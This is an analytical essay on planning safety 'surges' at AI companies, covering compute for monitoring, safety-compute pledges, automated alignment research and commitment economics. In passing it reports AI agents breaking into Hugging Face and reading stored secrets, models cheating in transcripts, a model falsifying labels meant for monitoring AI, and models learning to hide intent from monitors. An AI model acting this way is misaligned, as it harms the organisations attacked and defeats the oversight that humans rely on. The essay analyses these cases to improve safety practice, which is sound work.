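All of this can happen within hours if someone has prepared for it. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security software raised an alert about the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 secrets in the company's cloud storage for credentials. OpenAI has since been developing tools to halt evaluations across the company by type of work, agent or task.

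Restarting took much longer. OpenAI paused research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, then checked each kind of job separately before letting it resume. Four weeks later, a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which suggests the stricter rules had held up some of that work too.

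A surge plan therefore needs a queue of jobs that are ready to run, such as tests that are already built, scans of particular systems, and searches of stored transcripts. Each job should have permission to run in the secure environment and a named person who will act on the results. If the invented firm takes 12 units from research but has jobs ready for only 5, the other 7 units, or 7 per cent of its compute, will sit idle.

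### The cost of monitoring

OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it covers, though this varies widely between kinds of work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that the company would not pass the cost on to customers and had not disclosed what share of its total compute it was monitoring. Without that share, outsiders cannot work out how much compute monitoring uses in total.

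Suppose 15 of the invented firm's 41 units for research and training run agents with access to tools. Monitoring them with 20 per cent as much compute as they use takes 3 units, which raises safety and security use from 4 units to 7. Those 3 units are three-quarters of the compute the firm planned to move in stage 1, leaving 1 unit for everything else. Unlike the rest of the surge, monitoring continues to need compute for as long as the agents run.

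| Inference the firm monitors | Cost at 10% | Cost at 20% | Cost at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 units for research agents | 1.5 units | 3 units | 4.5 units |
| 55 units for customers | 5.5 units | 11 units | 16.5 units |
| Both | 7 units | 14 units | 21 units |

The bottom rows may be close to current practice. When OpenAI released Astra, it extended monitoring for misaligned behavior to all of the model's tool-using work for customers, at what it called "significant compute cost".

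If the compute for monitoring comes from the monitored teams' own allocations, a team with 15 units can run 12.5 units of agents and 2.5 units of monitoring, since 12.5 × 1.2 = 15. The team loses a sixth of its output without reducing any other team's compute. This discourages teams from running agents they do not need, but it also gives them a reason to argue that their agents do not need monitoring.

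A company can reduce the compute used for monitoring by sending less work to the monitors that use the most. If the first classifiers use a fraction a of the inference compute, and investigators then examine a fraction f of the inference with b times the compute that produced it, monitoring uses a + fb of the inference compute. With invented values of 2 per cent for a, 6 per cent for f and 3 for b, the total is 20 per cent. Halving f cuts it to 11 per cent, but the investigators will miss some cases they would have caught.

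Whether 20 per cent is justified depends on what it prevents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. At the time, OpenAI had such monitors on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on the evaluations involved in the incident. The estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight from the incident, but a day's warning would have been very valuable.

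Other protections use hardly any compute. OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. A company short of chips should adopt measures like these first.

### Working with a few per cent

Some safety teams may have too little compute to monitor much. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) describes a hypothetical AI company that is careless and rushed, where only ten employees take the risk of misaligned models seriously. He sometimes imagines them having 3 per cent of the company's compute. Their measures would have to require few resources and be easy to comply with, because colleagues would reverse anything that made their work harder.

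Several readers thought even 3 per cent of compute was generous. One reasoned that ten people among 1,000 researchers would start with 1 per cent, then get less because their work is worth less to the company than other research. He suggested 0.3 per cent, which he still thought was enough for useful work. The reply in favour of 3 per cent was that such a team could get more than its headcount would suggest by finding projects with obvious commercial value, such as monitoring internal use.

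At OpenAI's estimated rate, 3 units of compute would cover monitoring for 15 units of the imagined company's inference, with nothing left for other work. One unit would cover 5, and 0.3 units would cover 1.5. Shlegeris therefore wants researchers to develop safety techniques now that a team could use on a small compute budget. These percentages are guesses, but they show why a surge plan should state how much compute safety teams have before the surge, since doubling 0.3 per cent would still leave nearly all inference unmonitored.

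### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of safety compute in July 2023, when it said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It created a team to work on the problem, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment.

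Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sam Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Days later, Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it had never received close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. They also said OpenAI had never made clear how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant equal amounts each year, or very little until the fourth year.

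That July, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the promise. The company answered that it had committed at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety over several years, and that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company rather than a single team.

The 2023 announcement gives some support to both sides. In it, OpenAI introduced the compute together with the new team, but also expected many other teams to contribute. The bigger change in OpenAI's answer was the shift from superintelligence alignment to safety in general, which includes much of what a company does to make any product fit for sale. OpenAI gave no figures that would let outsiders check either version. The original four-year period ends in July 2027.

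How much compute OpenAI owed depends heavily on what "secured to date" means. The table uses invented numbers for a company that had 100 units of compute in the first year and doubled it every year, reaching 800 in the fourth.

| Reading of the pledge | Safety compute, year 1 | Safety compute, year 4 | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever the company has each year | 20 units | 160 units | 20% |
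| 20% of the first year's compute, every year | 20 units | 20 units | 5.3% |
| 20% of the first year's compute, once, spread over four years | 5 units | 5 units | 1.3% |

A commenter on *Ten people on the inside* thought that 3 per cent of a company's compute was probably more than OpenAI had promised. On these figures, that is true only under the last of the three readings of the promise. With a fifteenfold difference between readings, a company could keep such a promise under one of them and still leave its safety team short of compute.

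### What a checkable pledge has to define

An outsider can check a pledge only if it fixes the baseline, the period, the work that counts and the person who measures it.

| Term | What OpenAI's 2023 pledge left open | Entry for the invented firm |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | How to count compute "secured to date" | At least 7 per cent of all the compute the firm uses |
| Period | How much was due in each of the four years | Every quarter, with no carrying over |
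| What counts | Which teams' work counted | A published list of work, with no more than 3 of the 7 points for monitoring |
| Who measures | Nobody named | An outside auditor who can read the scheduler's logs |

The limit on monitoring matters because a firm could otherwise meet most of a large pledge through monitoring alone. If the invented firm monitored all its customer traffic and its research agents, it would spend 14 units on monitoring, and its safety total would reach 18 per cent. It could then claim to have nearly met a 20 per cent pledge without running any additional alignment experiments.

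The auditor should also report how long safety jobs waited and how many requests the firm refused. Low use can mean that executives withheld compute, as Fortune's sources alleged, or that the safety team had nothing ready to run.

Even a fixed share that everyone can check rewards spending whether or not it helps. Anthropic used to run an extra check on samples of its training data for consistency with the principles it sets for Claude. It stopped running the check routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed. A company under a strict quota might have kept running it. The firm should therefore be able to revise its list of eligible work, provided that it publishes each change before the quarter begins.

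### Compute in place of staff

Until recently, safety researchers used additional compute mostly to run larger experiments. In 2026, they also began using it to run AI agents that do some of their work. That August, Anthropic released *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models. The behaviors included deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth).

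Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote up a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score)/(perfect score − original score)

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.9 on a test scored out of 1 has closed 75 per cent of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scores zero if it leaves any one of them unimproved. They also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

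On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed 20 per cent. Twenty-eight researchers contributed ideas across seven of the ten problems, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison is biased towards the agents because the researchers had at most eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

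The difference in cost between agents and human researchers is still large enough to matter. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, compared with up to $7,200 for six people working eight hours each. The $960 excludes the cost of the chips for training the small models and the staff who built the benchmarks.

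Anthropic then tried the method on a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to correct an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. It closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would survive a long period of reinforcement learning, which a developer would need to know before relying on it.

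During a surge, these agents would help most with problems people can already measure. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise for a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. If a model starts behaving badly in a new way, people will first have to build several good tests for it, and additional chips will do little until those tests are ready.

Automated red-teaming, in which a model attacks a company's defenses to find weaknesses, seems closer to replacing human effort. Anthropic tested its system on the classifiers that block help with biological weapons and compared the results with those from bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the flaws they find. With the same eight questions for each of three generations of classifier, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the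 bounties had taken weeks to months.

This would be very useful in a surge, since a company could test a repaired classifier over a weekend. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had not yet published the full details when it announced the result in October. The test covered one kind of safeguard, and its 24 pairs were built from eight questions, so they are weaker evidence than 24 separate questions would be.

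Models also now do some of the work of finding security flaws. Amodei, quoted in Birchtree's *AI thinks different*, said that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 internal issues and called them representative of what AI is finding across the industry. This figure does not measure how serious the issues were or how many people were needed to fix them. Amodei also announced the transfer of more than 100 additional staff at the same time, so the figure is not evidence that compute made those people unnecessary.

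Repairs look much harder where a company does not control the software. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that Mythos had identified 23,019 issues in more than 1,000 open-source projects by May, 6,202 of them rated high or critical. Anthropic and outside firms had assessed 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed over 90 per cent. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to maintainers and knew of 629 repairs, or about 12 per cent. Some disclosures were recent, and maintainers may have fixed others without telling Anthropic, but the backlog is still large. A surge plan that buys more scanning should also assign more engineers to repairs at the same time, or it will mainly produce a longer list of known weaknesses that attackers would want to steal.

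Inside Anthropic, Claude also reviews the security of new projects. Anthropic reports that one such tool saved most of its application security team's time, and that teams may approve their own launches when Claude rates the risk low enough. This frees specialists for a surge, but if Claude wrongly rates a risky launch as safe, a specialist may never look at it.

### Relying on the models being checked

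Each of these savings depends on models working honestly, and a company may begin a surge because it has started to doubt that they do. In the alignment experiment, Anthropic used Opus 4.8 to search about 1,600 transcripts of Opus 4.8 agents for cheating and found attempts in 39, or 2.4 per cent. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that the search had caught most attempts, because the model still tends to reveal them in its reasoning, but it warned that future models might not.

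There are already signs of this problem. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* summarises case studies from July 2026 in which models from several developers misbehaved, in one case by falsifying labels meant for monitoring AI. A company that trained its monitors on such labels would train them to repeat the errors.

Using monitors to set rewards carries the same risk as training on a model's chain of thought. OpenAI's earlier research, quoted by The Next Web, found that monitoring a model's reasoning "can cause a model to hide its intent". When Anthropic added a classifier to its riskier training environments in the summer, it modified the classifier to avoid rewarding evasion. A team under time pressure could easily connect a monitor to the reward, because doing so quickly reduces the number of alerts.

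More testing does not help much if the tests measure the wrong thing. After its July incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed the potential for misbehavior this severe. Running the same checks ten times as often would probably not have revealed it either. Anthropic added a test with a misconfigured environment and no legitimate solution, similar to the conditions in which its models had misbehaved.

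The invented firm could check its monitors by planting transcripts of known misbehavior among the real ones. If a monitor catches all 50 planted cases, the firm can be 95 per cent confident that it misses no more than about 6 per cent of similar cases. The test gives little evidence about kinds of misbehavior that nobody thought to plant. Staff should therefore also read a random sample of the transcripts that the monitors passed, and at least one monitor should use a model from a different family than the model it watches. Both measures reduce the staff time that the monitors save, so the plan should reserve some specialists for this work rather than assign them all to train newcomers.

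## Accepting the costs in advance and being bound by them

A surge takes people and compute from work that other teams were counting on, so the plan has to state which losses the company will accept and give executives a reason to accept them when a surge happens.

### The costs to name

Most of the costs that a plan should accept in advance can be drawn from the 2026 cases. Anthropic froze most new features in the spring and delayed its next model in the autumn. OpenAI wrote that its September pause in training and evaluation came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A company that ships late loses revenue and some of its lead over rivals.

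Staff departures are easier to overlook. A researcher whose project stops can move to a rival that is still training models. People also leave when a company does too little on safety. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, complained that his safety team had been short of compute.

The table extends the invented firm's plan. It assumes that the next model will bring in $40 million a month and that the nearest rival is five months behind.

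| Cost | Most the invented firm will accept | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed model | Three months | The chief executive decides again, in writing |
| Frozen features | All launches during stage 2 | Launches resume one product at a time |
| Lost revenue | $150 million, of which $120 million comes from the late model | The finance chief reports to the board |
| Lost lead | Three of the five months | The board reviews what rivals are doing |
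| Departures | 15 of the 300 reassigned staff | Reassigned staff start to rotate back |

These rows overlap because one late model reduces both the firm's revenue and its lead over rivals, so adding them up would count the same delay more than once. The firm still needs a separate limit for each row because it may reach one limit long before the others. The lead is the hardest to measure because rivals hide their progress.

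Naming the costs early exposes disagreements while the firm can still change the plan. A head of product who rejects a three-month delay during a quiet month is unlikely to accept one in an emergency. Executives also agree to the figures before they know whose launch will be delayed. Sales staff can avoid promising customers dates that a surge would force the firm to miss.

A limit can do harm if executives treat it as a finishing date. Microsoft's security push took nearly twice as long as planned, and a firm that stopped at its limit might leave half the repairs undone. So in the invented firm's plan, reaching a limit prompts a new decision instead of automatically ending the surge.

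### Why a company may break its own promise

Someone who agrees to a cost in advance can still back out later. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up options. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has more reason to believe it will fight. Schelling applied the same reasoning to promises. Companies benefit from their legal "right" to be sued, because few people would sign a contract with a company they could not sue.

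Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a government may abandon its best plan even if its aims never change. In one of their examples, it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain and the government built no dams there. But people expect that once the houses exist, the government will find them worth protecting, so they build, and the government then builds the dams. The result is worse than if the government had been unable to change its mind.

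A surge can fail in the same way. Suppose it costs a company 6 units and yields benefits worth 10, but the company captures only 4 of them because a stolen or escaped model would mostly harm other people. The surge has a net benefit of 4 units overall but leaves the company 2 units worse off. When the time comes to carry it out, the company will decline unless it would lose more than 2 units by doing so.

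The company may promise a surge because the promise itself benefits it before any crisis. Suppose the promise brings it 3 units, because safety-minded engineers take jobs there and customers trust it more. If it keeps the promise, it ends up with 3 + 4 − 6 = 1 unit, which is better than never having promised. By the time of the crisis, though, it already has the 3 units and can keep all of them by declining to surge. Engineers and customers who foresee this will not respond to the promise, so the company gains from committing itself to a large penalty for breaking it.

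The expected cost of such a promise is also lowest when the crisis seems remote. If the company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will ever have to surge, the expected cost is 0.2 units, and even a small benefit justifies making the promise. If the probability rises to 50 per cent, the expected cost rises to 1 unit, and even a company that made the promise sincerely may look for a way out.

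Reputation can supply some of the penalty. Amodei describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, other companies become much more interested in the practice. A company that breaks its word could presumably lose candidates in the same way, if they notice. thezvi worries that some candidates may cite a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of how much it matters. A company cannot easily tell how large the reputational penalty would be, so reputation is a poor guarantee that it would lose more than 2 units by declining.

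Schelling also suggested that two parties who do not trust each other with a large exchange can divide it into small ones, so that each risks little and learns whether the other keeps its word. This approach suits a surge. A company that has published the size of its first stage can show within a week whether it moved the 100 people. Outsiders would then have some evidence about whether it will carry out the second stage, though keeping an easy promise is weak evidence that a company will keep a harder one.

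### Leaving a way out

A promise that nobody can escape has drawbacks too, because the trigger may turn out to be mistaken or the surge may prove far more expensive than expected. Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) models this trade-off for a government that hands interest rates to a central banker who cares more about inflation than it does. In the model, the best arrangement lets the government overrule the banker but penalizes it for doing so. The banker acts independently in ordinary times and gives way in an extreme shock to avoid being overruled, so the government never has to use its power.

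The same idea applies to the figures above. A surge yields 10 units in total, 4 of them for the company, and its cost varies. The company surges whenever the cost is less than 4 units plus the penalty for declining.

| Penalty for declining | Surge costs 6 | Surge costs 8 | Surge costs 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Declines | Declines | Declines |
| 3 | Surges | Declines | Declines |
| 6 | Surges | Surges | Declines |
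| No way out | Surges | Surges | Surges |
| Best for everyone | Surge | Surge | Decline |

Only a penalty of 6 gives the right answer in all three columns. It equals the benefit other people would have received, so the company has to weigh their loss along with its own. Nobody will know that figure exactly, but the table shows that a promise can include an escape clause and still be serious if the penalty for using it is high enough.

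A company could let its board cancel a surge on condition that it publishes its reasons within a week and pays a fixed sum to an outside body. Lohmann's result also suggests that a head of security who knows the board can cancel a surge will probably ask only for surges it would accept. The cancellation clause could then shrink the response to a crisis even if the board never uses it.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

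Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained the best-known promise of this kind. The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic committed in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

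Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful developer could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also described three practical difficulties in its announcement. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial did not settle the question, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Second, the federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable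 to meet the strictest safeguards on its own. RAND, a research institute, had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

The new version contains promises that depend on what competitors do. These promises refer to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that can compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
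|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon follow | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay as needed until its own precautions match or exceed theirs |
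| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The table has no entry for close competitors that are careless, the situation Anthropic used to justify the change and possibly the most common one. Amodei wrote in November that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a long lead. Anthropic admits that it often will not have enough information to tell which situation applies.

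The change can be read in two ways using the earlier example. If rivals would simply take Anthropic's place, a pause that once yielded 10 units might now yield 5, and at a cost of 6 it would no longer be worth having. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, took this position when he told Time that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Alternatively, the pause might still yield 10 units, but Anthropic would capture fewer of them. Dropping the pledge would then be the failure that Kydland and Prescott described. A company would probably give the same explanation in both cases, and outsiders cannot observe how much the pause would yield or how much of that the company would capture.

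In the CNN report *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, Duffy and Eadicicco presented the change as a response to competition. They also noted that in the same week the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic a deadline to loosen its restrictions on military use or risk losing a $200 million contract. They found no clear evidence that the deadline and the change were connected, and Anthropic was still refusing to drop its objections to AI-controlled weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

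The old pledge was weaker than it looked because it already let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a capability threshold without them. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, calls this clause a relaxation of commitments that did nothing to improve the response to a crisis. The whole policy was also easy to change. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so the company need not give advance notice.

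Still, the pledge had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic says it pushed the company to build better classifiers against biological and chemical misuse, and to apply stricter safeguards to its models in May 2025, at what the company calls reasonable cost. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept the pledge once compliance became expensive, because it withdrew the pledge before that happened. Withdrawing a promise openly in advance is better than breaking it in a crisis, because others can adjust. The withdrawal also suggests that the company expected a fairly small penalty for it.

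Other measures may have restored some of the lost force. Anthropic's board and the Trust must now explicitly approve any decision that relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, and in November it used that freedom to delay its next model. The delay is good evidence that a company can make a sizeable sacrifice without a rule forcing it to, but weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if the delay were longer and a rival were about to overtake it. Amodei promises to stop if he concludes that nobody can build AI safely, but thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would find that out.

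### Dated public goals

Version 3.0 also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, most of them with dates. Anthropic promises only to grade its progress openly and does not treat the goals as hard commitments. It hopes the list will be a "forcing function" that gets departments with different managers to work on the same thing. It acknowledges that such work can require sacrifices and conflict with immediate commercial priorities, which is also true of a surge.

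Anthropic soon had to put more urgent work ahead of the list. On 5 May, ten days before the deadline, it postponed the first phase of its "moonshot" security research to 30 September. The research included a mock-up of the company's main systems under extreme security and a method for checking that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic wanted the resources for a broader effort to harden its internal systems, which it expected to improve safety more.

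This happened in the middle of the spring security drive, which probably needed the same people. A surge can therefore delay other safety work as well as products. The invented firm's list of costs is missing a row for delayed safety work.

Anthropic graded its goals again on 19 October.

| Goal | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|
| Moonshot research, first phase | "Broadly achieved", 19 days after the postponed deadline; little work on physical security |
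| Internal red-teaming | Completed more than two months early |
| Following Claude's constitution, the principles Anthropic sets for its model | Retired in its current form; one part done less extensively than intended |
| Hardening internal systems | Still due by 1 July 2027, with datacenter and platform security added |
| Policy proposals | Two new ones, due on 15 December 2026 and 15 January 2027 |

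Publishing deadlines forced Anthropic to explain why it had put off the moonshot research. Without them, outsiders would probably never have learned of the delay. It is harder to judge whether the deadlines sped up the work, because nobody knows how fast it would have gone otherwise. Anthropic also decides what counts as success. While grading the moonshot research, it renamed one of the two projects from "provable inference" to "inference verification", because it had decided that several methods could serve its aim. That may be a sensible technical judgement, but it shows how easily a company can adjust a goal while grading its own work.

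Anthropic does not think dates always help. In May it decided against a new dated goal for its data retention practices because other internal processes would move the work forward. It has also promised to avoid lowering a goal merely because it failed to meet it. An outsider can partly test the May postponement against that promise because the company separately reported moving about 150 engineers that spring, though both reports come from Anthropic.

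A surge plan could make such postponements more predictable. The invented firm might publish a list of safety goals that a surge can delay, allow each to slip once by at most six months, and require that the people working on them move to more urgent safety or security work. Moving people from a safety goal to a product launch would then clearly break the rule.

### Competition and shared rules

Mengesha argues that companies invest too little in preparing for failures because society as a whole shares the benefits, while the burden falls on the company that slows down or keeps spare capacity. Companies also have reasons to keep their plans vague. A written trigger limits what managers can do later and weakens their position in negotiations with regulators and competitors. If it goes off too often, staff stop believing in it, and keeping its indicators up to date costs money every year.

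His argument concerns coordination between companies, governments and operators of critical infrastructure, but it also applies to a surge inside one company. The argument is theoretical, and he does not measure how much any company underinvests. The spring drive and the November delay show that the incentive to do nothing does not always prevent action.

Competition adds another difficulty. Suppose 3 of the 6 units a surge costs a company come from losing its lead to a rival. If both surge at once, neither loses its lead, so each one's cost falls to 3 units, below the benefit of 4. If only one surges, its rival gains those 3 units. The table shows the company's result in each case, excluding any benefit from its rival's surge.

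| | Rival surges | Rival declines |
|---|---|---|
| Company surges | 1 | −2 |
| Company declines | 3 | 0 |

Both companies would rather surge together (a payoff of 1) than not at all (0). But each does 2 units better by declining, whatever the other does, so an agreement between them will hold only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds 2 units. Agreeing on shared limits reduces the cost of a surge, but the companies still need that penalty.

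It also matters whether the companies agree on which capabilities are dangerous. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change in which players had to jointly contribute enough money to avoid a disaster. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know exactly how much was enough, even among those who wanted it to succeed. AI developers are in a similar position because they disagree about which capabilities are too dangerous to build without better safeguards.

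Mengesha proposes a public registry to make promises more credible. Developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans that state the event that would trigger action, what they would do and which resources they would commit. They could also post bonds, which they would forfeit if a declared trigger occurred and they did not act. In the first example, a bond of 3 units would be enough to make the company surge. A company could avoid losing its bond by declaring a trigger that would almost never occur, so the registry would also have to score the quality of each plan. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public compute or eligibility for government contracts.

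On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for rules that would apply to their competitors. Amodei proposed five principles for federal law, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out in detail:

- Developers would assess risks when they start training or using a frontier model internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
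- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk to society was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and a regulator could extend the wait.
- The authorities could block models that reached a given capability without meeting the matching safety and security standards.

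Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version of the waiting period on its own. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose, which fits the company's account of the collective action problem. It will accept a short delay alone and a longer one if its rivals have to wait too. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they comply with the law.

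In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked for shared standards. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each of a series of capability thresholds. According to NDTV Profit's summary, OpenAI says it now makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. OpenAI also plans to keep publishing its perplexity scores, although they are commercially sensitive.

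If every developer published such scores, each could better judge whether a rival was pressing ahead. That would help with the uncertainty in the climate experiments, but it would not punish anyone for declining to surge. Amodei's proposal goes further because a regulator could stop a model, which would also change the company's own calculation. Suppose the invented firm could not train its next model until its security improved, and starting sooner was worth 3 units. The firm would then capture 7 units from a surge that costs 6, so it would have a reason to surge without any other penalty.

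Critics raised different objections to Amodei's proposal. In Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*, Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, said that no authority could enforce a capability threshold before good measurements existed. He also suspected the leading US companies of wanting barriers against cheaper Chinese rivals. thezvi supports mandatory risk assessments but doubts that a law could stop an unwilling company from gaming them. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning superintelligent AI.

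Desai's first objection is serious, and Anthropic's trouble with ambiguous thresholds supports it. The objection applies less to the waiting period, although someone would still have to decide which models are "much more capable".

Legislation may take years. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have called for a bill, but that the White House may not be receptive. None of the five principles Anthropic's CEO named would require a developer to write a surge plan or say how many people it would move. For now, a company that wants to bind itself must use its own promises, contracts and corporate structure.

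### Investors and directors

Executives may fear that shareholders will punish them for a surge. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, and announced the length of its delay on 30 November. The shares closed that day at $106.45, up 15.9 per cent, according to the Associated Press story carried by WPXI.

The rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay. Amodei's essay contained other news, including that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own wherever possible, partly for security. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day as this passage attracted attention. Investors may have bought Anthropic's shares because they expected Claude to take business from such companies. Some may have hoped that regulation would hold back competitors. Anthropic had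 also already disclosed the delay, though not its length, in its October filing.

To separate one piece of news from ordinary price movements, economists usually estimate how a share normally moves with the market and then calculate

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return),

where *a* is the share's usual daily return when the market is flat and *b* is its usual sensitivity to the market. They typically estimate both from a hundred or more earlier trading days. Anthropic's shares had been trading for only seven days, counting 30 November itself, so nobody could know what a normal day looked like. Even a good estimate would cover all of that day's news about the company together.

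The share price does show that announcing a six-week delay need not cause an immediate collapse, which may reassure a board considering a short surge. It helps little in predicting the reaction to a six-month delay, or to one that lets a rival take the lead. A share price also reflects only what investors expect to gain. In the first example, it would include the company's 4 units of benefit but not the 6 that go to everyone else.

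Anthropic's directors do not have to follow the share price. The company is a public benefit corporation, which means its charter names a public benefit alongside profit. Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and that public benefit. Courts will normally accept their balance if the directors are informed, have no personal stake in the decision, and do not choose something that no person of sound judgement would approve. The directors could therefore approve a surge that costs 6 units and returns 4 to the company, and justify it by its benefit to other people.

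Directors of an ordinary company also have wide discretion, but they would need to argue that the surge served shareholders in the long run. They could often argue this honestly, because the theft of a model might cost the company far more than a delayed release.

The same law leaves directors of a public benefit corporation equally free to decline. It requires them to balance the interests but doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Only shareholders can sue over that balance, so members of the public whom a stolen model might harm cannot. At a listed company, the shareholders who sue must together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

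OpenAI, which is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, accepted a tighter rule when it restructured in October 2025. Under its agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, its directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. That removes one reason to refuse a costly surge, and it gives public officials, as well as shareholders, grounds to object if the directors refuse one for profit. The directors would still have to judge whether the surge served the mission, and they could conclude, as Anthropic did in February, that falling behind would serve it worse.

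## Who decides to activate the plan

A company's directors can approve a costly surge, but they are rarely the first to learn of a danger. The people who notice it first usually cannot delay a launch or reassign a hundred engineers. A surge plan therefore has to specify who may activate it and how far the surge can go before someone more senior must agree.

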